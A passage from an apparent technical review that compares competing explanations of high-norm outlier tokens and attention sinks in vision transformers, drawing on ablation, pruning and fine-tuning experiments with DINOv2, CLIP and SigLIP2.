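They repeated the experiment on masked autoencoders fine-tuned to classify ImageNet from the average of the patch tokens. The classifier in these models ignores the [CLS] token, so the token is effectively a register. Fixing it to its average did not change accuracy in the Base, Large or Huge model (82.6%, 85.5% and 86.7%).

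This adds less evidence than it appears to. The Base and Large versions have no massive activations, so their register can't be the kind of constant that Sun and colleagues describe in CLIP. A token that did nothing would also pass the same test. To show that the model needs the register as a constant, an experiment must also show that the model performs worse when the constant changes. Sun and colleagues showed this for the activations in CLIP, but they report no such comparison for registers.

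### Predicting the outlier direction from the weights

If an outlier token is constant, its value should be recoverable from the model's weights alone. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) tried to do this for DINOv2 ViT-g in *SINDER*. They first used 500 ImageNet images to measure how similar the model's outliers are at the output. Two outliers in the same image differed in direction by 3.1 degrees on average, compared with 72.8 degrees for patch tokens in general. Between images, the average outlier directions differed by 5.5 degrees.

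Wang and colleagues' conclusion that outliers contain essentially no information about the image was premature. The outliers had an average norm of 434, and two vectors of that length at an angle of 5.5 degrees are about 42 apart. An ordinary token had a norm of only 57.6, so that difference could hold content, though researchers disagree about whether models use it.

Their explanation for the shared direction starts from the power method, a standard way of finding a matrix's leading eigenvector. Multiplying almost any vector by the same matrix over and over turns it towards that eigenvector, and if the eigenvalue is larger than 1, the vector also grows without limit. A stack of transformer layers is not a single matrix, so Wang and colleagues approximated each layer by one:

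1. They assumed that the image consists of a single token. Its attention weight is then always 1, and the attention step reduces to the value and output matrices.
2. They ignored the division by the standard deviation in layer normalisation, which leaves only linear operations.
3. They replaced the nonlinear part of the MLP with the linear map that best fitted its outputs on 100,000 random inputs.

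If A is the resulting matrix for the attention step and C the one for the MLP, a layer with its residual connections multiplies the token by E = (I + C)(I + A), apart from constant terms. The layers up to layer i together give

$$G_i = E_i E_{i-1} \cdots E_0$$

Singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into a sum of terms σuvᵀ. Each term multiplies the input's component along v by σ and outputs the result along u. If the largest σ is much larger than the others, the output points along its u, the leading left singular vector, for almost any input. Wang and colleagues used this vector as their predicted outlier direction.

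The prediction was very close to the measured direction after layer 20 and less accurate from layer 15, where the outliers emerge, to layer 19. Even the prediction from the matrix for a single attention step, I + A, was within 40 degrees of the measured direction after layer 19. Two random directions in the model's 1,536 dimensions would be nearly at right angles, so this crude approximation did much better than chance.

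The theory explains the outliers' direction better than it explains why they occur. The matrices are the same for every patch, so it doesn't explain why only about 2% of patches become outliers. It considers only one token, so it leaves out competition for attention, and it can't show whether the constant is useful. The power method also suggests gradual growth, but Jiang and colleagues found that the outliers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 appear after the MLP of one particular layer.

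### Repairing DINOv2 without registers

Wang and colleagues regard the outliers as a defect of the weights and repair it with light fine-tuning. For each training image, their algorithm goes through the layers until it finds one with at least three outliers, which it identifies by their alignment with the predicted direction. It then trains the model to make each of these tokens resemble a weighted average of its immediate neighbours. The training can change only the singular values of the weight matrices in the ten preceding layers, excluding the query and key matrices. The procedure used 30,000 unlabelled ImageNet images and took about six hours on one V100 GPU.

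The table compares the repaired ViT-g with Meta's two versions. All three backbones were frozen. CAUSE is a method for segmenting images without labels.

| Test | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with registers | DINOv2 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe (accuracy, %) | 86.53 | 87.10 | 86.29 |
| ADE20k segmentation, linear probe (mIoU) | 48.83 | 49.03 | 51.11 |
| VOC2012 segmentation, linear probe (mIoU) | 83.05 | 83.27 | 84.63 |
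| VOC2012 segmentation, CAUSE (mIoU) | 55.8 | 48.9 | 62.9 |
| NYUd depth, linear probe on last layer (error) | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.337 |
| NYUd depth, DPT decoder (error) | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.249 |

After the repair, dense prediction with simple classifiers improved, and classification got slightly worse. Depth estimation with DPT, a larger trained decoder, didn't improve. Removing outliers probably accounts for only part of the gains. The version with registers also has no outliers among its patches, but it beat the original by only 0.2 points on ADE20k, compared with 2.3 for the repaired model. Training tokens to resemble their neighbours may itself help segmentation.

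These results also raise a difficulty for the attention-bias view. If a model depends on a constant token, it should do badly without outliers or registers, but the repaired DINOv2 lost only a quarter of a point on ImageNet. Fine-tuning may have given the model another way to produce the bias, perhaps with [CLS] or a token of moderate norm as the attention sink.

Some outliers may also have survived, because the algorithm skips any layer with fewer than three. At the training resolution of 518 × 518 pixels, an image has 1,369 patches, and about 32 of them would be outliers at the rate Darcet and colleagues measured. The algorithm could reduce these to two and still treat the image as clear, and one or two could be enough to supply a constant. Wang and colleagues obtained similar scores with the threshold set to zero, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the scores don't measure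 how many outliers were left.

### Which replacements should be harmless

If outlier tokens act as constant attention biases, any plausible constant should work as well as the real token. This could be the token's average over many images, which worked in Sun and colleagues' experiments, or the same token from another image, since its key and value would be nearly the same. The type of image should make no difference, so a model should classify aircraft variants as well with averaged registers as with real ones. It should also be possible to add a suitable constant to a trained model without further training.

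The word "plausible" matters because a vector of zeros is also constant, but the later layers didn't learn to work with it. Under this view, zero-ablation should therefore do harm, so that harm is no evidence that the token stored anything. Masking an outlier should also do harm in any layer where it receives much attention.

If a model still performs well on a task when its outlier tokens are replaced with their average, but not when they are replaced with zeros, the task requires the constant part of those tokens and not the part that varies between images. This would not refute the view that outliers store image information, because other tokens may hold the same information. On the attention-bias view, the detailed image content that probes find in outliers must be a by-product.

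Not every vision transformer needs a constant of this kind. Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in DINOv2-small or in the Base and Large masked autoencoders. In the Large masked autoencoder, coordinate 927 is large in every token. It can add a constant to the values, but it can't make a head attend to one token over the others, because it raises all the scores for a given query by about the same amount and the softmax cancels the increase. This model still reaches 85.5% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, so the need for massive activations must depend on how a model was trained as well as on the softmax.

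## The view that high norms are a symptom of a wider background bias

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a late sign of a fault that vision transformers of every size have from the start of training. The two earlier views both assume that outlier tokens do something useful for the model.

In their account, a model trained only on whole-image targets, such as class labels or captions, takes a shortcut by spreading information about the object into the background patches, which are often the majority, and then building [CLS] mainly from those. They call this lazy aggregation and name two causes. First, an image-level target specifies what is in the picture but not where, so training does not penalise a background token for containing information about the object. Second, global attention lets that information reach every patch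 within a single layer.

### The patch most similar to [CLS]

To compare models with and without outliers, Shi and colleagues define a Patch Score, the cosine similarity between a patch's final token x and the final [CLS] token c:

$$S_p = \frac{x_p \cdot c}{\|x_p\|\,\|c\|}$$

Because the score is divided by the lengths of both vectors, an outlier scores highly only if it points in nearly the same direction as [CLS]. Convolutional networks have no [CLS], so for them c is the average of the features at all positions.

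Point-in-Box is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box that annotators drew around the object. The test uses ImageNet validation images with one annotated object. The comparison model is ResNet, a standard convolutional network.

| Point-in-Box (%) | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on class labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| DINO (no labels) | 71.1 | 45.3 | not reported |
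| OpenCLIP (captions) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

These figures are the best evidence for the view. Registers removed the high norms from the supervised ViT and from OpenCLIP, but Point-in-Box fell slightly in both. The DINO transformer has no outliers, yet it scores 26 points below the ResNet trained with the same method. Something other than outliers must be keeping these scores low.

The scores are less clear evidence of a preference for background. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the object covers 35.8% of the image in the average category. A patch chosen at random would fall on the object in very roughly 36% of images, so a score of about 40 is close to chance, and a model that avoided the object should score well below chance. The distribution of scores in a supervised ViT-B/16 is a clearer sign of bias, because background patches dominate the high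 end and object patches cluster lower.

Some of the near-chance scores may come from using the last layer. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), a classifier that received a single patch token from the last layer classified 75.75% of images correctly on average, and 80.16% with the best patch position. The paper concludes that this layer mixes the tokens until they all contain roughly the same information. If so, tiny differences would determine which patch ranks first. Computing the Patch Score one layer earlier would help test this explanation.

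The comparison with ResNet may also be flawed, because ResNet's global vector is a plain average and [CLS] is not. But averaging doesn't seem to explain ResNet's advantage. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that ViTs trained with average pooling localise less clearly in their higher layers than ViTs with a [CLS] token.

### Masking parts of the picture

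Shi and colleagues also ranked the patches of each image by Patch Score, masked some of them in the input, and reran a supervised ViT-B/16. Masking the highest-scoring patches, up to 70% of them, did not hurt accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the lowest-scoring patches lowered accuracy by up to 60 points.

An earlier draft under the same title, by Shi and Yang, adds a random-order baseline. With a large part of the image masked, accuracy was 81.1% when high-scoring patches were masked first, 70.3% in random order, and 22.3% when low-scoring patches were masked first. Masking most of a photograph at random lowers accuracy by only about 11 points, so part of the result is due to redundancy in photographs. Redundancy is a much weaker explanation for the 59-point gap between the two rankings, which shows that accuracy depends least on the pixels of patches whose final tokens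 most resemble [CLS].

If a background token resembles [CLS] even though its own pixels hardly matter, its content presumably came from elsewhere in the image. This fits the first step of lazy aggregation, in which object information spreads into the background, but it doesn't show that [CLS] then collects the information from there. [CLS] and the background tokens could be similar because they both get their information directly from the object. Patches on the object might resemble [CLS] less because they also keep local detail.

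Shi and colleagues say the result confirms that the model relies on background. A model that relied on background pixels would lose accuracy without them, so the claim can only be about which tokens hold the information.

The probe also provides little evidence about outlier tokens in particular, because it masks up to 70% of the patches, whereas outliers made up about 2% in DINOv2 ViT-g. Masked patches also remain in the sequence as tokens. Outliers tend to arise in uniform areas, such as groups of adjacent blank patches, so the masked image may well produce new ones.

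### Larger patches and shorter-range attention

Shi and colleagues tested the proposed causes in two training experiments. In the first, they enlarged the patches of a ViT-Base, which reduced the share of background tokens by about 10%. In the second, they replaced global attention in a ViT-Small with attention inside small windows, so distant patches could no longer exchange information directly.

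| Model | Change | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Point-in-Box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 16-pixel patches | 62 | 44 |
| ViT-Base | 28-pixel patches | 55 | 52 |
| ViT-Small | Global attention in all layers | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| ViT-Small | Windows in four layers | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| ViT-Small | Windows in all layers | 63.9 | 59.8 |

Both changes raised Point-in-Box, as this view predicts, but lowered accuracy. The lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the rise, because when Shi and colleagues tracked a ViT-B/16 through training, Point-in-Box rose only from about 42% to 44% while accuracy climbed from about 10% to 60%. They take the flat curve as evidence that the bias begins at the start of training. It could also mean that the model never learns to give the object the top score, since an arbitrary ranking would also start near chance.

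The patch-size result is the weaker of the two. Increasing the patch size from 16 to 28 pixels divides a 224 × 224 image into 64 patches instead of 196, and a larger patch is more likely to touch the annotated box. Some of the eight points may come from this, depending on how the metric treats patches on the box's border.

Windowed attention is a more direct test of whether information spreads over long distances, but it tests Patch Score, not norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm tokens in Swin, a transformer that uses windowed attention throughout and shifts the windows between layers. All the Swin models they show have fewer than 90 million parameters. The high-norm tokens formed clusters on meaningful regions, unlike the isolated specks in plain ViTs. So unrestricted attention isn't necessary for high norms in general, though it may be necessary for isolated high-norm tokens.

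### LaSt-ViT

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose LaSt-ViT (short for LazyStrike ViT), which changes how the model forms [CLS]. It averages selected patches instead of letting attention collect the information freely, and it selects them separately for each channel (each coordinate of the tokens). Let x_ij be channel j of patch i at the end of the network.

1. For each patch, take the Fourier transform along the channels, multiply it by Gaussian weights that damp rapid variation, and transform back. This gives a smoothed value x̂_ij.
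2. Compute a stability score, which is high when smoothing changes a positive value little (ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero):

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_{ij}}{|\hat{x}_{ij} - x_{ij}| + \varepsilon}$$

3. For each channel, pick the K patches with the highest scores and average their original values. The averages for all channels together form the new [CLS]:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} x_{ij}$$

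A value that smoothing lowers from 2.0 to 1.9 gets a score of about 19, and one that it lowers from 2.0 to 1.0 gets a score of about 1. Shi and Yang set K to half the patches by default (98 of 196). To see what the model selects, Shi and colleagues counted the channels in which each patch made the top K. After training, the patches with the highest counts lay on the object.

The rationale is that object patches vary less from channel to channel than background patches do. This is an odd assumption, because the order of channels in a transformer is arbitrary. Shuffling the channels and rearranging the weights to match gives a model that computes the same function but has different smoothed values. A model trained with this pooling may learn a suitable order, but the smoothness isn't a natural property of objects.

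Shi and colleagues trained an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 with several kinds of pooling and tested it on ImageNet and VOC segmentation. The ablation suggests that the Fourier step matters less than the selection.

| Pooling | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8 | 10.7 |
| Average of all patches (K = 196) | 55.3 | 13.5 |
| Maximum in each channel | 53.1 | 71.9 |
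| LaSt-ViT, K = 1 | 53.5 | 72.7 |
| LaSt-ViT, K = 98 | 56.2 | 75.9 |

Max pooling uses no Fourier transform and gets within four points of the full method on segmentation, though it does somewhat worse on classification. Averaging all patches also builds [CLS] from patch values but does badly, so the gain doesn't come merely from building [CLS] out of the tokens that the test compares with text. How a model pools its patches during training clearly has a large effect on what the patches end up containing, which supports the general view more than the particular theory of stable channels.

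LaSt-ViT raised Point-in-Box from 42.7% to 55.1% for the supervised ViT, from 39.8% to 50.1% for CLIP, and from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO. (The paper elsewhere reports 45.3% for the unmodified DINO.) DINO and CLIP came within four points of their ResNet counterparts, but the supervised ViT remained 13 points below its counterpart. High norms disappeared from the supervised and CLIP models.

The largest gains came on tasks that compare frozen patch tokens with text. Zero-shot segmentation on VOC rose from 17.1 to 72.4 mIoU for CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 49.0 to 75.0 for ViT-B/16. On ADE20K, ViT-B/16 rose only from 3.1 to 8.3. In object detection with a frozen ViT-B/16, average precision on COCO categories outside the detector's training set rose from 17.5 to 33.3. Shi and colleagues made these CLIP models by fine-tuning existing weights on 640 million samples, so the extra training may explain some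 of the difference, but hardly a gap as large as the one in the pooling comparison.

The gains were smaller but still clear for models trained without text. A DINO ViT-Small with LaSt-ViT found objects in VOC 2007 with a CorLoc of 64.4%, compared with 61.9% for LOST, an established method that uses DINO features. Thresholding the Patch Score to separate objects from background gave 41.9 mIoU for a supervised ViT-Small, up from 29.5.

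The advantage disappeared in a test from the earlier draft. Shi and Yang's method changed average precision on standard COCO detection from 47.6 to 47.4 for a supervised model and from 50.3 to 50.6 for DINO. The ordinary patch tokens evidently contain enough information about location for a trained detector to use. LaSt-ViT may mainly repair the relation between patches and [CLS].

### High norms as a late sign

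In their appendix, Shi and colleagues connect these findings to outlier tokens by showing that patches with higher norms usually have higher Patch Scores. Disordered Patch Scores appear from the start of training in models of every size, while high norms emerge only in the middle or late stages in larger models. Since LaSt-ViT removes both, they conclude that high norms are a symptom of the background problem. They suggest that this problem builds up over training and leads to uneven gradient updates that reinforce certain activations, but they do not test this.

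The order of events fits the finding that outliers in DINOv2 appear only after a third of training. The rest of the argument is weaker. LaSt-ViT changes training throughout, so it could remove disordered scores and high norms for separate reasons. OpenCLIP Base also has outliers, so high norms aren't confined to larger models.

Shi and colleagues' explanation of why the original DINO has no outliers also fails. They credit its training on small local crops, which they say supplies the local supervision that other models lack. But the large versions of DINOv2 have outliers, even though DINOv2 also uses local crops and, as Baxevanakis and colleagues point out, adds the iBOT loss on individual patches. Size is a simpler explanation, since the original DINO transformers come only in Small and Base, and DINOv2 has no outliers at those sizes.

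DINOv3 is better evidence of a wider problem, because its patch features got worse over long training despite its registers. Siméoni and colleagues saw segmentation performance begin to decline after about 200,000 iterations, while ImageNet accuracy kept rising. The best version of Gram anchoring raised ADE20K segmentation from 50.3 to 55.7 mIoU and left classification almost unchanged (88.2% before, 87.9% or 88.0% after). But the timing doesn't match lazy aggregation, because these patch features started out good and deteriorated later.

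Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, trained a DINOv2 ViT-L with attention biases to suppress high norms without adding tokens. Giving [CLS] and the patches separate normalisation parameters raised average segmentation from 64.5 to 65.6 mIoU and reduced the depth error from 1.232 to 1.178, while classification fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. So dense features can still improve after the high norms are gone. However, Marouani and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to the shared processing of [CLS] and patch tokens, not to a reliance on background.

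Their measurements also make the Patch Score harder to interpret. The layer normalisation before attention pushes the similarity between [CLS] and patches to near zero, or below zero in the standard DINOv2 and DeiT-III. A patch that resembles [CLS] in the residual stream may therefore differ considerably from it in the input to the attention heads. Lappe and Giese also found that in large DINOv2 models with registers, [CLS] draws little on the patches in the last layer, so similarity to [CLS] is a poor guide to what those models used.

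It is also unclear how far the score is independent of norms. Shi and Yang defined it as a plain dot product, which grows with a token's length, but the Point-in-Box figures for the unmodified models and the models with registers are identical in both versions of the paper. If the dot product produced those figures, an outlier could rank first just because of its length. However, the two formulas would mostly agree if the tokens had already passed through the final layer normalisation.

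Much of the disagreement with Darcet and colleagues comes from defining "artifact" differently. They used it for a token with a high norm, while Shi and colleagues use it for a background patch that resembles [CLS]. Registers remove high-norm tokens from the patches and were never meant to align patches with [CLS], so a low Point-in-Box score doesn't show that they failed. They also help on some dense tasks.

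The background view predicts a different result from ablation than the other views do. If [CLS] gathers its information from many background tokens, hiding just the few with extreme norms should lower accuracy only slightly, whatever the layer. Shi and colleagues did not test this. They masked pixels and changed training but never removed a token inside the network.

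## What happens when outlier tokens are masked at different depths

Under the storage view, masking outlier tokens should do the most damage before other tokens have read information from them. Under the attention-bias view, it should do the most damage wherever the outliers receive much attention, and under the background view, it should do little damage at any depth. These predictions are hard to test because a model can replace an outlier that has been removed.

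### Substitutes for a removed sink

Lu and colleagues looked for attention sinks in CLIP ViT-L/14 by removing them one at a time. They number the model's 24 layers from 0 to 23.

1. Run the image through layers 0 to 8 as usual.
2. Run layers 9 to 13, and at layer 13 find the strongest sink, a patch token to which [CLS] attends more than to itself.
3. Mask this token from layer 9 onwards and rerun layers 9 to 13.
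4. Repeat until no token meets the criterion.

Each time Lu and colleagues masked the strongest sink, another token grew to an extreme norm and drew the attention instead. They call the two or three sinks that appear without intervention massive tokens, and the others artifact tokens. Since other researchers use "artifact" for any outlier, "substitute" is a clearer name for the second group. Substitutes emerge in a rough order, each growing to an extreme norm only after enough of the tokens ahead of it are masked.

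So CLIP doesn't depend on any particular patch becoming a sink. It may still depend on having one.

### How a few tokens come to dominate

Lu and colleagues switched off attention in layers 9 to 12 to find out which part of the network produces the large norms. Some tokens still became massive, so the MLPs must produce them, mainly those in layers 11 and 12. However, some tokens that don't usually become massive also did. Masking a set of tokens throughout layers 9 to 12 produced the same massive tokens as masking them only in layers 9 and 10 and then switching off attention in layers 11 and 12. Attention in layers 9 and 10 therefore selects which tokens will become massive, from candidates that earlier layers have already determined. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar order in DINOv2, where outliers appear after an MLP and attention sinks follow in the next layer.

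Lu and colleagues explain the selection by mutual suppression. They measure how the value vectors of token j line up with token i:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{x_i}{\|x_i\|} \cdot \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} v_{h,j}$$

Here x is a token's vector, v is the value that token j sends through head h, and H is the number of heads. A negative result means that j's contribution points against token i's vector and tends to shrink it. In layers 9 and 10, the results between candidates were strongly negative, but this effect was gone by layer 12. A candidate with a slightly larger norm therefore shrinks the others more than they shrink it, and the MLPs widen the gap.

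The researchers' best evidence that competing tokens can shrink a massive token comes from masking the largest one. In layers 9 and 10, they dropped everything this token sent to other tokens but let it attend to itself as before. After layer 9, it was unchanged, while the competing tokens were larger than usual. After layer 10, it was smaller than in a normal run, and by layer 13 it was much smaller. The only change for this token was that its competitors had grown, so they must have shrunk it.

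It is less clear how the earlier layers choose the candidates. Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, suggest that a model needs several layers to identify uninformative patches. They tested this on SigLIP-B/16 by blacking out the background of photographs, which made the uninformative patches obvious. Outliers emerged earlier and grew larger than in the original photographs. Removing the object instead had almost no effect.

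### The effect of removal at each layer

Lu and colleagues then replaced sinks with the nearest normal token at different layers of CLIP ViT-L/14 and plotted retrieval performance on COCO as curves.

| Where | Tokens overwritten | Effect on retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sinks form | Future sinks | None, because other tokens become sinks |
| After the sinks form | Massive tokens only | Small drop |
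| After the sinks form | Massive tokens and substitutes | Considerable drop |
| Final layers | Massive tokens and substitutes | Improvement |

The considerable drop is good evidence that the middle layers need sinks of some kind. It doesn't show why they need them, because overwriting a sink also amplifies the ordinary patches, just as masking it does.

In *Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) report results from a similar test on the 12-layer CLIP ViT-B/16. They used an outlier-detection algorithm to pick the ten most unusual patch tokens, about 5% of the total, and replaced each with the average of its neighbours. They varied the layer at which the replacement started and measured segmentation on VOC.

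| Removal starts at layer | VOC segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|
| No removal | 58.2 |
| 1 | 33.5 |
| 3 | 40.4 |
| 6 | 45.6 |
| 8 | 38.0 |
| 9 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 12.4 |
| 11 | 22.1 |
| 12 | 60.3 |

In both studies, removal helped at the end of the network and did the most harm somewhat earlier. The results differ in the first layers, where Lu and colleagues found no effect and Bai and colleagues measured a drop of up to 25 points. The algorithm may explain this difference, because it always picks ten tokens and so presumably replaces ordinary patches in the first layers. If the removal continues through all later layers, as Bai and colleagues' description suggests, it would remove many of the substitutes as well.

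On that reading, masking from layer 6 onward would include all the masking done from layer 9 onward, yet it does far less damage. Perhaps steady masking from an early layer keeps large outliers from forming, which disturbs the later layers less than suddenly removing sinks that already dominate attention.

Some of the collapse may also have little to do with outliers. In a separate test, Bai and colleagues replaced ordinary attention in one layer at a time with a version that compares keys with keys or queries with queries. This worked well in the last layer, but changing any other layer lowered the score to below 14. They conclude that the earlier layers are very sensitive to interference. Replacing ten random tokens at each layer would show how much of the drop to 8.1 is specific to outliers.

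Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, avoid the problem of the fixed number. They replace a token only if a few coordinates account for most of its norm, which leaves ordinary patches alone. Doing this just before the last layer raised average mIoU on four segmentation benchmarks from 27.5 to 28.0. Doing it any earlier made segmentation worse, and they think this is probably because later layers depend on a bias that the outliers supply. They point out that outliers from different images and layers have a cosine similarity above 0.98, though a few massive activations could account for most of that, as in DINOv2.

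### Why removal helps in the final layers

The gains that Lu and colleagues report from overwriting both groups of sinks in the final layers are mostly small. Both models are ViT-L/14.

| Test | Unmodified | Sinks overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO image retrieval (Recall@1) | 35.33 | 37.47 |
| CLIP, COCO text retrieval (Recall@1) | 56.06 | 57.74 |
| CLIP, ImageNet (accuracy, %) | 75.96 | 76.26 |
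| CLIP, VOC segmentation (mIoU) | 66.60 | 66.96 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet (accuracy, %) | 78.62 | 78.62 |
| DINOv2, VOC segmentation (mIoU) | 77.54 | 79.65 |
| DINOv2, ADE20k segmentation (mIoU) | 44.48 | 44.72 |

(They describe the ImageNet test as zero-shot, which can't have its usual meaning for DINOv2, a model without a text encoder.)

Their explanation is that [CLS] gathers much of its information in the late layers. Until the last layers of CLIP, a linear probe classified images less accurately from [CLS] than from the average normal patch token. An attention sink in those last layers leaves less attention for the informative patches. This fits the gains in retrieval, which depends on [CLS].

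Segmentation may improve simply because overwriting an outlier gives its location a sensible local label. Bai and colleagues' comparison of replacements supports this. The average score over five segmentation benchmarks was 36.7 without removal, 37.9 when neighbouring tokens replaced the outliers, and 36.1 when the mean of all normal tokens replaced them. Both replacements remove the outliers, so the difference between their scores must come from what they put in the outliers' place.

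*Improving Image Clustering with Artifacts Attenuation via Inference-Time Attention Engineering* (Nakamura, Nozawa et al., 2024) changes only the attention in DINOv2's last layer, not the tokens. Before the softmax, it lowers the attention score from [CLS] to each outlier to the lowest score from [CLS] to any patch. It identifies outliers by the length of their query vectors. In the Base model, these lengths fall into two distinct groups even though the output norms do not, which is another sign that output norms miss some outliers in smaller models.

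They then clustered images with k-means, using only [CLS], and classified images by their nearest neighbours (k-NN). The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the change.

| DINOv2 model | STL-10, clustering | CIFAR-100, clustering | ImageNet, k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 75.65 → 82.76 | 64.26 → 65.02 | 82.04 → 82.07 |
| Large | 65.78 → 70.51 | 68.69 → 69.04 | 83.50 → 83.62 |
| Giant | 55.91 → 56.01 | 68.99 → 69.50 | 83.51 → 83.54 |

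The seven-point gain on STL-10, a set of ten broad categories, may overstate the benefit of masking. Clustering accuracy on this dataset falls from 83% for the Small model to 56% for the giant one, although larger DINOv2 models are generally better classifiers. The score seems to depend more on how k-means happens to divide the features than on how much information they contain. The k-NN results barely change, which suggests that [CLS] doesn't need outliers in the last layer, but gives little reason to think that outliers do much harm there.

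Nakamura and colleagues also applied the method to models with trained registers, where it lowers attention to the registers. For the giant model, k-NN accuracy on ImageNet went from 83.65% to 83.72%. Lappe and Giese had found that [CLS] in this model depends heavily on registers in the last layer, but recognising the class apparently doesn't require what [CLS] receives there from the affected registers. However, only some of the registers stand out by their query length, so the others remained visible and could still have supplied information.

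### Pruning the patches around a sink

Token pruning saves computation by deleting tokens partway through a network, which makes it a much harsher test. In *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) ran each image up to block 0, 3, 6 or 9 of a 12-block model, kept about 10% of the patch tokens, chosen as one or more randomly placed square regions, and ran the remaining blocks on those. They repeated this 1,000 times per image and counted how often the model predicted the same class as on the full image.

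DINOv3 has a [CLS] token and four registers, which pruning normally leaves in place. SigLIP2 has neither, so its sinks form on patches, and pruning usually deletes those patches. The table gives the percentage of unchanged predictions. For DINOv3, the classifier used only the average of the remaining patches.

| Tokens kept | Block 0 | Block 3 | Block 6 | Block 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3: random patches, [CLS] and registers | 43.9 | 45.2 | 49.4 | 55.2 |
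| DINOv3: random patches only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 36.0 |
| SigLIP2: random patches only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 8.7 | 38.8 |
| SigLIP2: also the five highest-norm patches | 2.7 | 10.6 | 36.6 | 66.0 |
| SigLIP2: also five random patches | 0.9 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 43.5 |

Keeping five outlier tokens out of 441 quadrupled SigLIP2's score at block 6, while keeping five random tokens raised it by only three points. Adding a test-time register helped almost as much as keeping the outliers (30.9% at block 6), but an extra token without the outlier activations made no difference. The DINOv3 result is harder to interpret because Wyatt and colleagues removed [CLS] together with the registers.

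This experiment shows that sinks matter, but both the storage view and the attention-bias view can explain why. By block 6, a SigLIP2 sink could have collected information from all 441 patches, so it might preserve some of what pruning deletes. Alternatively, it might only supply the constant that later layers depend on. Protecting sinks copied from a different image would distinguish between the two explanations.

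After pruning at block 3, Wyatt and colleagues found a replacement sink at block 6 in only 14% of runs, counting any token with more than five times the median norm as a sink. Replacement sinks formed far more reliably in CLIP, but Lu and colleagues removed only a few tokens at a time. The 40 or so patches that survive pruning may often include none suited to becoming a sink.

The improvement at block 3 remains unexplained. The five highest-norm tokens at that depth have little overlap with the later sinks. They include only 3% of the five highest-norm tokens at the end of an unpruned run, compared with 80% at block 6. Protecting the five tokens at block 3 still raised the score from 0.6% to 10.6%, even though a sink had formed by block 6 in only 17% of runs. When one did form, it was a protected token 92% of the time.

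### What an ablation without an effect can mean

If masking every outlier at layer 9 of CLIP leaves accuracy unchanged, this shows only that the model doesn't need those particular outliers. To learn whether it needs a sink at all, the experimenter has to check the norms and attention in later layers for substitutes and remove those too.

The same null result is more informative when the tokens are masked at a later layer. If the MLPs in layers 11 and 12 enlarge the token norms, no new sink should replace one that is masked well after layer 12. The improvements from masking in the final layers therefore probably come from a model that is working without sinks.

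Substitution is also less of a concern when the replacement can serve as a sink, like the average registers that Parodi and colleagues used.

### How well each view explains the role of depth

The storage view fits the general pattern, in which removing the sinks does the most damage soon after they form and none at the end, when other tokens have had time to read from them. It fits less well with the small effect of removing only the massive tokens after they have formed. Unless other tokens already held copies, the stored information would be lost, and a substitute would have only a few layers to collect it again.

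Substitution is easier to explain if sinks act as attention biases, because any token with the same massive activations would have nearly the same key and value. This view also predicts that removing sinks hurts in the middle layers, but not that it helps in the final layers, where sinks still draw a lot of attention. The bias may no longer be useful by then.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that sinks serve different functions at different depths. In DINOv2 ViT-g, most sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, so a head that attends to them adds almost nothing. Sinks in deeper layers had values of ordinary length and sent nearly the same vector to every token, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting.

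They tested this by changing the sinks' values and measuring how much the final patch tokens changed. For the near-zero sinks, setting the value to exactly zero made little difference, but blocking attention to them was disruptive, as expected if they serve to absorb attention. For the broadcasting sinks, removing the contribution did matter, and another sink's value was a much better replacement than an ordinary token's. This favours the attention-bias view, but the replacement was not perfect, so these sinks may also carry some content specific to the image. The division by depth may not hold for every model, since Lu and colleagues found that the massive tokens in CLIP have unusually small values after layer 12.

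Kim and colleagues come closest to replacing sinks with an explicit attention bias. From the middle layers onwards, they add keys and values averaged over outlier tokens from other images and delete the model's own outliers. This improved the accuracy of models that store numbers at low precision, where a few huge activations cause large rounding errors. Low-precision models benefit from losing outliers anyway, so the gain doesn't show that a full-precision model would keep its accuracy after the same change.

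The background view fits these results least well, since removing a few outliers does considerable damage in the middle layers of CLIP and SigLIP2. Wyatt and colleagues also estimated how much each patch helps preserve the prediction, then divided the share of positive contributions from outside the object's box by the share of patches there. A ratio of 1 means that background patches matter as much as those on the object. With pruning at block 9, the ratio was 0.31 for DINOv3 and 0.37 for DeiT, a ViT trained on class labels, so the object's patches still mattered most at that depth. In SigLIP2 the ratio was close to 1 at block 6, but it fell to 0.36 when the five highest-norm tokens were protected from pruning, which suggests that the model's apparent reliance on background came from losing its sinks. These ratios don't entirely rule out lazy aggregation, because the [CLS] tokens of DINOv3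 and DeiT weren't pruned and could already have contained information from the background.

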